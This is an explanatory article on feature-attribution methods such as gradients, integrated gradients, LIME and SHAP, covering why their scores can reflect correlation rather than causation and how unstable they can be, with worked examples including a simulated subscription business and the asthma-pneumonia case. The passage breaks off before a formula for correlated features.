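# Feature-attribution explanations: correlation, causation and sensitivity to small input changes

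## Attribution scores, causes and stability

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much each input contributed to one prediction. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the columns in a bank's table of loan applicants. If a model rejects an applicant, the attribution might give income a large negative score and age a small positive one, and a reader would conclude that income contributed most to the rejection. For an image, the pixel scores form a second image, called a saliency map or heat map.

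Nearly all of these scores are post-hoc explanations, computed after training for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing them. The scores often reflect correlations in the data that readers mistake for causes, and they can change greatly when the input barely changes. Both faults limit the conclusions the scores can support.

### How the methods compute a score

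The trained model is f, and the input being explained is x = (x₁, …, x_d). The output f(x) is a single number, such as a predicted risk of default or a classifier's score for the label "dog". The score that a method gives to feature i is φᵢ.

The cheapest method takes the gradient, the slope of the output in the direction of one feature:

φᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Saliency maps often show its absolute value. A close relative, gradient times input, multiplies the slope by the feature's own value:

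φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Both methods depend only on the slope at x, which can be misleading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives the single-feature example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, entirely because of x. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a slope of only 0.034, so both methods score the feature as close to irrelevant.

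Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), get round the flattening. The method needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent (an all-black image, say, or the average applicant). It averages the slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

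φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the flattening curve, with 0 as the baseline, the result is 0.993, the function's full increase. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues started from a list of such properties because, without one, it is hard to tell whether an odd-looking score comes from the data, the network or the attribution method.

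Occlusion needs no slopes. One replaces a feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records the drop:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many such replacements at random. Each sampled neighbour of x has a string z of ones and zeros that records which features kept their value and which lost it. LIME runs the model on all the neighbours and fits a linear formula g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d to the outputs, with the coefficients that minimise

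Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here x_z is the neighbour that corresponds to z, the weight π(z) is larger for neighbours close to x, and the penalty Ω(g) keeps the formula short. The fitted coefficients are the scores. The neighbours are drawn at random on each run, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) treats this as instability built into the method.

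The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In this setting the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. Now let the features arrive one at a time. Each earns whatever change in v its arrival brings, and its score is the average over all possible orders of arrival:

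φᵢ = Σ_S ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d sets, so in practice people use SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Some of these methods compute exact values for particular kinds of model, and others estimate them. KernelSHAP, one of the estimators, is a LIME-style regression with specially chosen weights. All the methods have to fill in the unknown features, either from what is likely given the known ones or independently of them. The two choices agree when the features are independent of one another.

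A linear model with independent features is the easy case. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, take f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature has mean 0, and explain the output at (1, 1, 1). The Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. Adding the third feature, for example, raises the expected output by 3 regardless of which features were added before it. With 0 as the baseline, the other methods give the same scores. The slopes are 1, 2 and 3 everywhere, so integrating them from the baseline to the input doesn't change them, and neither does multiplying them by the inputs, which all equal 1. Setting the third feature to 0 lowers the output by 3, from 6 to 3. LIME without its penalty recovers the coefficients exactly because the model is already linear.

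At the input (2, 1, 0), the gradient is still (1, 2, 3), but every other method now gives (2, 2, 0), which is each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Both answers are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the other methods divide up the gap of 4 between this output and the output at the baseline. Readers do confuse the two, and one misstatement that Sarpong and Commey report from published applied papers is that raising feature i by one unit would change the prediction by φᵢ units. Here the other methods give the third feature a score of 0, but raising it by one unit adds 3 to the output.

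When features interact, attribution scores also depend on the baseline. Consider f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients give 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, since only the second has changed. Occlusion from (0, 0) gives each feature 1, so the scores add up to twice the output being explained. These results support Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

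### Correlation, common causes and interventions

None of these formulas describes how the features came to have their values. Causal diagrams show this with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Two variables correlate when they tend to vary together, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. Quite different causal diagrams can produce the same correlation.

In a chain X → M → Y, the feature X affects the outcome Y through an intermediate variable M. For example, rain makes roads slippery, which leads to accidents. X and Y correlate, and changing X would change Y. But for someone who already knows the state of the road, rain adds no information about accidents.

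In the diagram X ← Z → Y, Z is a confounder, a common cause of the feature X and the outcome Y. It makes X and Y correlate even though neither causes the other. For example, low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle predicts storms without causing them.

In the diagram X → C ← Y, both arrows point into C, which makes C a collider. Knowing the value of a collider creates a new correlation between its causes. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or because the tank is empty, and the two faults may be unrelated. But once a driver knows that the car will not start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery far more likely.

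An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to a value from outside. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe it as cutting a variable off from its usual causes, which in the diagram means deleting every arrow that points into X. Suppose that pressure is low on half of all days, that the barometer reads correctly, and that storms follow on 60% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. On days when the needle points to "low", the chance of a storm is 60%. If someone opens the case and pushes the needle to "low" every morning, the chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%, exactly what it was before anyone touched the instrument. In symbols, with a confounder Z as the only complication:

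P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y | x, z) · P(z)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. A low reading is evidence about the pressure only if we observe it rather than force it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, applied this distinction to attribution scores, and much of the later argument about Shapley values depends on it.

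### Three questions a score might answer

If a weather model takes the barometer reading as an input, that reading will get a high attribution score. The model's output depends on the reading, so entering a different number changes the forecast. The reading is also associated with storms in the data. Altering it would not alter the weather, though a reader could take the score to mean that it would.

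The word "cause" can refer to what changes a model's forecast or to what changes the storm itself, so the two are easy to confuse. Janzing and colleagues therefore distinguish the true features of an object in the world from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The numbers cause the output in a trivial sense, and an engineer can find out how by varying them, without knowing the causal relations among the true features. Varying the numbers cannot show what those relations are or whether a feature affects the real outcome.

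In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) used simulations to quantify all three answers. They generated data from five small causal diagrams, with 50 random choices of arrow strengths for each, trained a standard predictor built from decision trees, and computed SHAP scores for it. Because they had written the diagrams, they also knew each feature's true effect, which is the change in Y, in standard deviations, when an intervention moves the feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The table gives averages. The correlations are doubled to put them on the same scale as the effects. SHAP scores are on a different scale and can be compared only with each other.

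| Causal diagram | Feature | Correlation with Y (doubled) | SHAP score | True effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Y | X₁ | 1.34 | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| X₁ ← Z → Y | X₁ | 1.15 | 0.07 | 0 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₁ | 1.08 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| X₁ → X₂ → Y | X₂ | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.58 |
| Y → X₁ | X₁ | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0 |
| X₁ → C ← Y | C | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0 |

A feature that causes the outcome and a feature that the outcome causes both score 0.52, because they are equally useful for prediction. The chain shows the opposite error. X₁ has a substantial effect on Y but scores almost zero, because X₂ is also an input and X₁ adds little to the prediction. In the common-cause diagram, the score is close to the true effect, but only because Z is one of the features. Ordinary regression on all the features at once succeeds and fails in the same cases, with coefficients of 0.00 for the confounded feature and 1.37 for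 the feature that Y causes.

*FADO* is an attempt to extract the true effects from the same table of data. Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the effects in a new dataset from the observations alone, using many artificial datasets with known effects. It estimated effects close to zero for all three features with no effect, but put the direct cause at 0.66, half the true value. It did worse where, in theory, the data cannot reveal the direction of causation. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects on small linear systems with non-Gaussian noise and 0.79 on comparable Gaussian ones. The researchers also tested it on real data from a randomised e-mail campaign, to which they had added a noisy copy of the outcome as an extra column. The network gave the copy a large effect (1.03) and the e-mail practically none (−0.01). Observational data can therefore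 sometimes support an answer about effects, but only under assumptions about how the data arose, which no attribution formula supplies.

### What people want the scores for

*Feature salience* (2026) lists what practitioners hope to use attribution for: checking and correcting models and data, scientific discovery, and recourse, which is advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. Whether attribution is suitable depends on which of these uses is intended.

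An engineer who checks a model wants to know what its output depends on, however odd the dependence. Often the aim is to find shortcuts, or spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no meaningful connection to the task. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tests LIME and integrated gradients as detectors of shortcut words in text classifiers. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies attributions to models of gene activity in individual cells. It reports that they exposed both known marker genes and possible shortcuts, though the biological conclusions depended on suitable baselines and controls. An attribution score can at best show that the model relies on a signal, so the engineer has to know already whether that signal belongs to the task.

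Chen and colleagues contrast a bank, which needs attributions "true to the model", with cancer researchers who look for genes that govern the response to a drug and need attributions "true to the data". Biologists usually do not care about the model itself. Many models could fit the same measurements about equally well, so a gene that one model does not use may still deserve further tests. Attributions that are true to the data are a reasonable way to shortlist genes, but they only show association, and the biologist ultimately wants to know which gene, if altered, would change the response.

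Recourse, or helping someone obtain a better decision, is a difficult case because it involves both the model's output and the person's actual circumstances. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a rejected loan applicant who is told that income was the most important feature and that credit card debt contributed nothing. The applicant learns something about the refusal but not what to do next. If several features correlate, an ordinary attribution may give all of them high scores, whereas a causal one would help the applicant focus on changes that affect the outcome. The best action also depends on the applicant's goal. An action that changes the model's output and secures the loan may not improve the applicant's ability to repay it, and vice versa.

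The formulas for attribution scores do not guarantee that a high-scoring feature is associated with the outcome, because a model's output can depend on a feature that has no such association. This happens with suppressor variables, which help a prediction by removing noise from another feature. *Feature salience* nevertheless describes as widespread, among both developers and users, the belief that a feature with a high score must be informative about the task.

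### Stability and how to measure it

The other fault is instability. An explanation method is stable when nearly identical inputs with nearly identical predictions get nearly identical explanations. The definition requires similar predictions because when the prediction changes sharply, a sharp change in the explanation may be appropriate. Researchers also test how explanations respond to changes in the model or the method's settings, but changing the input is the simplest test because everything else stays fixed.

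Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, illustrate the worry with a pathology image. A classifier labels the image malignant, and the saliency map highlights one region, which a doctor may then examine more closely or even biopsy. If a second image looks identical and is also labelled malignant, but its map highlights a completely different region, the doctor has no good reason to prefer one site to the other.

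Three measures of stability are common in the literature, and a simple example shows how their results can differ. Five features have the scores (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), and a small change in the input changes these to (4, 5, 3, 2, 1), swapping the top two features.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the features before and after. One replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks, which *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) writes for two attribution maps A and B as

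ρ = cov(R(A), R(B)) / (σ_R(A) · σ_R(B))

where R stands for the ranks and σ for their standard deviation. The value is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and near 0 for unrelated ones. In the toy case it is 0.9, which sounds reassuring even though the most important feature has changed. Shared zeros can push the figure up as well. According to *A Note about* (2018), two random lists of 784 positive scores, the size of a small image of a digit, have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places.

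The top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features that stay in the top k, so it covers only the features a reader is likely to notice. In the toy case it is 0 with k = 1 and 100% with k = 2, so the figure means little without its k. It should also be compared with chance, because two unrelated rankings of d features share k/d of their top k on average. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets k to half the number of words in the text, so unrelated explanations would overlap by 50% on average. The same study sets negative rank correlations to zero before averaging them, so the average correlation for unrelated explanations would also be somewhat above zero.

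Ranks ignore how far the input moved. The local Lipschitz estimate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, takes the distance into account. It is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a small neighbourhood of radius ε:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖ / ‖x − x*‖, over all x* with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε

If the swap in the toy case followed a change of 0.1 in the input, the scores changed by √2 ≈ 1.41, so the ratio is about 14. The estimate is the largest such ratio a search finds. Each trial requires a new explanation, so the search has to stop early, and the true maximum may be higher. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 trials, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they compare each example only with real examples close to it.

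L has no ideal value. For the linear model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, the gradient is constant, so its L is 0, while gradient times input has an L of 3, and nobody would call either unstable. L also depends on the output's units. Switching a model's predictions from dollars to cents makes L a hundred times as large without changing the rank of any feature. A low L also isn't evidence that a feature causes the outcome. A linear model that forecasts storms from a barometer reading has a constant gradient, but moving the barometer's needle doesn't change the weather.

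How stable an explanation should be also depends on its use. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies partly on the object in the picture and partly on background noise, with different noisy pixels mattering in each image. For someone debugging the classifier, the explanation should probably include those pixels, since they affected the output, and an explanation that varies between similar images may accurately reflect how the model behaves. For someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the pictures, they argue, the explanation should include only what the model uses consistently across similar images, and may need to be more stable than the model itself.

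## Subscription renewals and hidden common causes

The SHAP documentation includes a worked example of how a company could make bad decisions based on correct attribution scores. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg and two colleagues (2021) simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. Because they wrote the simulation, they could compare the SHAP scores with each feature's true effect, which a company with ordinary customer records cannot do.

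### The simulated business

The company records eight features of each customer: sales calls received, interactions with the company, the regional economy, time since the last product upgrade, the discount on offer at renewal, monthly usage, advertising money spent on the customer, and bugs reported. Two other variables matter but are missing from the company's records. One is how much the customer needs the product, and the other is how many bugs the customer actually runs into. The causal diagram has these arrows:

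- Product need (hidden) → renewal, discount, monthly usage, bugs reported
- Bugs faced (hidden) → renewal, bugs reported
- Monthly usage → renewal, ad spend, bugs faced
- Last upgrade → renewal, ad spend
- Sales calls → renewal, interactions, product need
- Economy, discount and interactions → renewal

No arrow runs from ad spend or bugs reported to renewal, so changing either would not affect renewal. The other arrows represent fairly ordinary business relationships. The sales force offers bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested. Customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they are also more willing to report them. The company targets its ads at heavy users and customers who recently upgraded.

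The simulation turns these variables into a chance of renewal with the formula

log-odds = 7 · (0.18·need + 0.08·usage + 0.1·economy + 0.05·discount + 0.005·calls + 0.015·interactions + 0.1/(upgrade/4 + 0.25) + 0.05·(1 − bugs faced/20) + 0·ad spend + noise − 0.45)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of renewal. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds. One extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. Raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds only 0.175.

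Dillon and colleagues trained the model with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They gave the model the eight recorded features but neither of the hidden variables. They stopped training when more trees no longer improved the predictions for customers held back for testing.

### The SHAP curves and the true effects

For each feature, Dillon and colleagues plotted the customers' SHAP scores against the feature's value. A rising curve means that higher values go with a higher predicted chance of renewal. They then found the feature's true effect by carrying out the intervention do(X = x) in the simulation's code. They set the feature to a single value for every customer, reran the simulation with the same random seed, and recorded the average renewal rate. They repeated this for up to 20 values.

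The table compares the two for five of the features. Its last column gives the effect on one customer's log-odds, which follows from the coefficients in the simulation.

| Feature | SHAP curve | True effect | Size of true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Rises | Rises | +0.7 from worst to best |
| Sales calls | Rises too little | Rises | About +0.27 per call |
| Discount | Falls | Rises slightly | +0.175 from 0 to 50% |
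| Bugs reported | Rises | None | 0 |
| Ad spend | Rises | None | 0 |

The three features with the largest SHAP scores overall are the discount, ad spend and bugs reported. Two of them have no effect on renewal, and the third has an effect in the opposite direction.

The curve for the economy is right because, in this simulation, the economy is independent of every other influence on renewal, recorded or hidden. Bug reports, however, depend on need. A customer with a need score of +1 reports about 73% of the bugs they face, while a customer with a score of −1 reports about 27%. Many reports are therefore a sign of strong need, and the model uses them as a proxy for need, which is not one of its inputs. Running into a bug lowers the log-odds of renewal, but only by 0.0175, far too little to offset the association between reports and need.

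Discounts are misleading for the same reason. Customers with a need score of −1 get an average discount of 31%, compared with 19% for those with a score of +1. The second group's greater need raises its log-odds of renewal by 2.52 relative to the first group, while the first group's extra 12 percentage points of discount raise its log-odds by about 0.04. Of two otherwise similar customers with the same need, the one with the larger discount is more likely to renew, but the company can't make that comparison because its data contain no measure of need.

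Monthly usage and the last upgrade influence both ad spend and renewal, and both are in the data, so the model could have used them and ignored ad spend. In the simulations by Flaxman and colleagues, including the common cause among the features brought the other feature's score close to zero. Dillon and colleagues attribute the different result here to regularisation, which XGBoost uses to favour simpler models and avoid fitting noise. Ad spend carries information about both usage and upgrades, so a model that relies on that one column can be simpler and still predict well.

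Sales calls are a milder case. One more call adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly, 0.105 through additional interactions, and 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Interactions are also a feature of the model, so SHAP assigns them much of the credit for the calls' effect. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP curve came closer to the true effect.

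The model can still predict renewals well, although the article gives no accuracy figure. Customers who report more bugs do renew more often, and a finance department forecasting revenue should want the model to use that fact. SHAP also works as intended, since its curves show how the model uses each feature. The problem arises if a team trying to retain more customers reads the same curves as advice, because it would then introduce more bugs, cut discounts and spend more on advertising. Someone would presumably object to introducing bugs, but the advertising is more dangerous because it sounds sensible, and the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

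*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point that one can check whether a model's predictions match the outcomes, and whether an explanation matches the model, without checking whether the model works the way the world does. The retention model could pass the first two checks but fail the third.

### Double machine learning

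The company can correct the error about advertising with the data it already has. Dillon and colleagues do this with double machine learning, a method that Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues describe in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016). Let D be ad spend, Y renewal and X the other recorded features. The basic version assumes that

Y = θD + g(X) + U

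D = m(X) + V

where θ is the effect of one more unit of advertising, g and m are functions of any shape, and U and V are noise. The estimate takes three steps.

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the other features, and subtract its prediction from the actual spending. The remainder, V̂, is the spending that usage, upgrades and the other features do not explain.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features, and subtract its prediction from the actual outcome. Call this remainder Ỹ.
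3. Fit a straight line that predicts Ỹ from V̂. Its slope is θ̂ = Σ V̂ᵢỸᵢ / Σ V̂ᵢ².

Heavy users see more advertising and renew more often, but the subtraction removes both tendencies. In the simulation, customers who received unusually heavy advertising for their type did not renew unusually often for their type. The P-value was 0.85, which means that if advertising had no effect, chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero 85% of the time.

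A high P-value does not prove that the effect is zero, particularly in this simulation. The code sets ad spend to usage multiplied by a random factor between 0.90 and 0.99, plus a fixed amount for recent upgraders, so very little variation in ad spend should remain once the method has accounted for usage and upgrades. We know that the true effect is zero only because the simulation was written that way.

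Chernozhukov and colleagues show that training one flexible model of renewal, subtracting its estimate of g(X), and relating what remains to ad spend tends to fail, because regularisation distorts the estimate of g and the distortion carries over into θ. In their simulation with random forests, the single-model estimates were badly biased, while those from the double version centred on the true value. With two models, the main error depends on the product of their individual errors. Suppose, ignoring constants, that each model's error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.3). With 10,000 customers, each error is about 0.06 and the product is about 0.004. The product is smaller than the ordinary sampling error of 1/√n, or 0.01, but a single model's error is about six times that sampling error.

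The method also uses cross-fitting, which splits the customers into groups and computes each group's remainders with models trained on the other groups. Otherwise, if a model had partly memorised a customer's outcome, subtracting its prediction would also remove some of the noise, which can bias the slope.

Even with these safeguards, the answer can depend on the choice of algorithm. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data on how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on the online platform MTurk. Reasonable choices of algorithm gave substantially different estimates, sometimes different enough to change the conclusion.

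The analyst also has to choose which features to control for. For example, controlling for interactions when estimating the effect of sales calls would remove the part of the effect that passes through interactions. Dillon and colleagues suggest that when in doubt it is generally safer to control for a feature, because leaving out a common cause tends to create effects that do not exist, whereas unnecessary controls tend to hide or split real ones. Colliders are an exception, since controlling for one can create a spurious association.

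For discounts the method fails outright. Dillon and colleagues repeated the three steps for discounts, controlling for all seven other recorded features, and obtained a large negative effect where the true one is slightly positive. The reason is that the remainders still contain need. If Z is the hidden cause and γ is its effect on the outcome, then with unlimited data the estimated slope approaches

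θ + γ · Cov(V, Z̃) / Var(V)

where Z̃ is the part of Z that the recorded features cannot predict. The second term disappears only if the unexplained part of the discount is unrelated to need. Here γ is large and positive, and the covariance is negative because salespeople give bigger discounts to customers with less need. If the other features revealed nothing about need, the simulation's coefficients would put the second term at roughly −8 on the log-odds scale, against a true θ of 0.35. More customers would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

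Chernozhukov and colleagues state at the outset that θ is a causal effect only if, given the controls, D is unrelated to the other influences on the outcome. The company cannot check this condition from its table alone. Shapley variants that use a causal graph have a similar limitation, because somebody has to supply the graph.

The company could instead try to measure need, or something closely related to it. It could also assign discounts at random, which would break their link with need. Where a full experiment is impossible, partial randomness may help. For example, a company that cannot assign customers to use a new feature can e-mail a random selection of customers to encourage them to try it. If it grants a benefit only to customers above $5,000 a month in revenue, it can compare those just above and just below that threshold.

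### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers encountered the same problem in the mid-1990s, long before SHAP or LIME existed. A large American project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method learned a set of simple rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

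Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than patients in general. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide admissions might have sent them home without the care that made their risk look low.

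Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

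Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. The model adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect every part of it. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, and it too learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers again suspected that the reason was earlier or more aggressive care. They could repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk.

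The asthma rule was visible in the models themselves, so people could find it without a post-hoc explanation. Readable models make such patterns easier to notice and remove, but they learn them just as other models do. Caruana and colleagues warn that readers may be tempted to interpret their curves causally, and point out that some curves would change if the model were retrained with other features added or removed.

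The causal diagram differs from the one for discounts, because need is a common cause of discounts and renewal, whereas intensive care lies between asthma and survival. The low predicted risk is correct as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients as they do, but not if the prediction changes the treatment. In his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana therefore calls this a good model for health insurers that needs repair before it guides treatment. Experiments are also harder to arrange than in the subscription business, because randomising the care of seriously ill patients is usually unethical.

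### Scores reported as findings

Most researchers who use SHAP or LIME have no simulation to check their scores against, and many report the scores as facts about the world anyway. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business research papers that had used either method to explain a model. In 63 (42%), the researchers drew conclusions about the data from the scores. Another 15% used ambiguous wording. A typical claim was that positive SHAP values show that a feature has "a facilitative effect" on the outcome. Some papers went on to recommend policies, and one proposed SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

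Leading journals published 76% of the papers that misread the scores and 73% of the whole sample, so the problem was about as common in those journals as in the sample overall. The figures depend on how Ragodos and colleagues judged each paper's wording, and the 150 papers were not a random sample. However, their standard was fairly lenient. They asked only whether a paper treated the scores as evidence of how features relate to the outcome in the data, which need not be a causal claim.

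Ragodos and colleagues also tested whether the scores can support such claims, using simulated loan applications with a known, linear approval rule. SHAP scores matched the signs of the true relationships no better than random numbers did. Some mismatch is expected, because SHAP scores for a linear model depend on each feature's distance from its mean. A feature that helps applicants should therefore get a negative score when its value is below average. After they divided the scores by that distance, the average rank correlation with the true effects rose from about 0 to about 0.6.

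Their results for LIME are harder to dismiss, because they had set it up to estimate slopes. They generated 100 datasets with independent features and no noise in the outcome, and trained models with accuracies between 82% and 99%. With more than 20 features, LIME got the sign of the slope right only about half the time. A score also describes only one trained model, and other models may predict just as well.

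Ragodos and colleagues still consider the scores useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. They cite a study of restaurant survival by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find important features and then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. Some clinical researchers now describe their results in similar terms. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (2026), a study of patients with brain haemorrhages, calls its SHAP interpretations "hypothesis-generating".

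This is a reasonable defence, though the hypotheses may not be very good. If a retention team tried to keep customers by changing the three highest-scoring features, it would find that two have no effect and one has the opposite effect to the one its curve suggests. *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports a related problem in simulations of how exposures over a lifetime lead to disease. SHAP performed well when the causal pattern was simple, but as the patterns became more complex, it often picked out variables not on the true causal pathway.

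Odd results can be more useful than plausible ones. In the retention example, the analysts see strange curves for bugs and discounts, so they consult their business partners, who know how the sales force sets discounts and which customers report bugs. This helps the analysts identify the missing variable, product need. The advertising curve looks reasonable, so they have no reason to ask about it.

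People can call SHAP scores non-causal and still use them to help select interventions. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* (2026), a study of early cognitive decline, states clearly that a high SHAP score does not mean that changing the feature would change the outcome. Yet its system takes modifiable features from the SHAP ranking, such as walking speed, and matches them with existing intervention guidelines. Those guidelines may rest on good evidence, but the SHAP ranking adds no evidence that making someone walk faster would protect their memory.

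## Correlated features and inputs the model ignores

In the subscription business, the scores were misleading largely because the company's records lacked an important variable. Correlation among the recorded features can cause errors even when no variable is missing. Cickovic and Serafino tested this in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff. They used two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows, 50 features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of features plus noise. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated, mostly weakly, in the other, where the median absolute correlation between two features was about 0.20. They consider this pattern typical of credit-risk and economic data.

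Cickovic and Serafino trained four kinds of model on each dataset: linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance. The last two describe a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. Partial dependence plots show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled. The researchers compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the true order, set by the weights in the formula that generated the outcome. They did this 500 times.

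With independent features, the rank correlation with the true order was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative values. For comparison, moving the most important of ten features to last place, and the other nine up by one, gives a correlation of 0.45. In many runs, a feature that belonged in the top three dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up. An analyst with a single real dataset gets only one run and can't tell whether its ranking is close to the true order.

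Cickovic and Serafino conclude that correlation obscures what drives a model's behaviour, but they compared the scores with the formula behind the outcome, and the models may have learned something else. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If a model uses the average of the two, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.97 with those of the right formula. An explanation that scores both features equally would describe this model correctly, even though the outcome doesn't depend on x₂. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the related point that importance scores from an inaccurate model need not reflect how the data arose.

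Cickovic and Serafino do not report their models' accuracy or compare the attribution scores with what each model had learned. Their simulation is good evidence against treating the scores as facts about the outcome, but it is weaker evidence that the methods misdescribe the models.

### Two sets of scores for one prediction

Some of the disagreement can come from the explanation itself, because there is more than one way to compute a Shapley value. Consider a model that plainly uses only one of its two inputs:

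f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. The average output is 0, so the scores must add up to 1.

The calculation uses v(S), the expected output when only the features in S are known. Both versions give v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1 and v({1,2}) = 1, but they give different values for v({2}), the expected output when we know that x₂ = 1 but do not know x₁.

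Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, fill in x₁ independently of x₂. The average of x₁ is 0, so v({2}) = 0 and

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})] = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = ½[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({1})] = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

Observational Shapley values, also called conditional, fill in x₁ from what is likely given that x₂ = 1. Among such cases the average of x₁ is 0.9, so v({2}) = 0.9 and

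φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55

φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45

A feature that the model ignores now gets almost half the credit. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose standardised features have correlation ρ:

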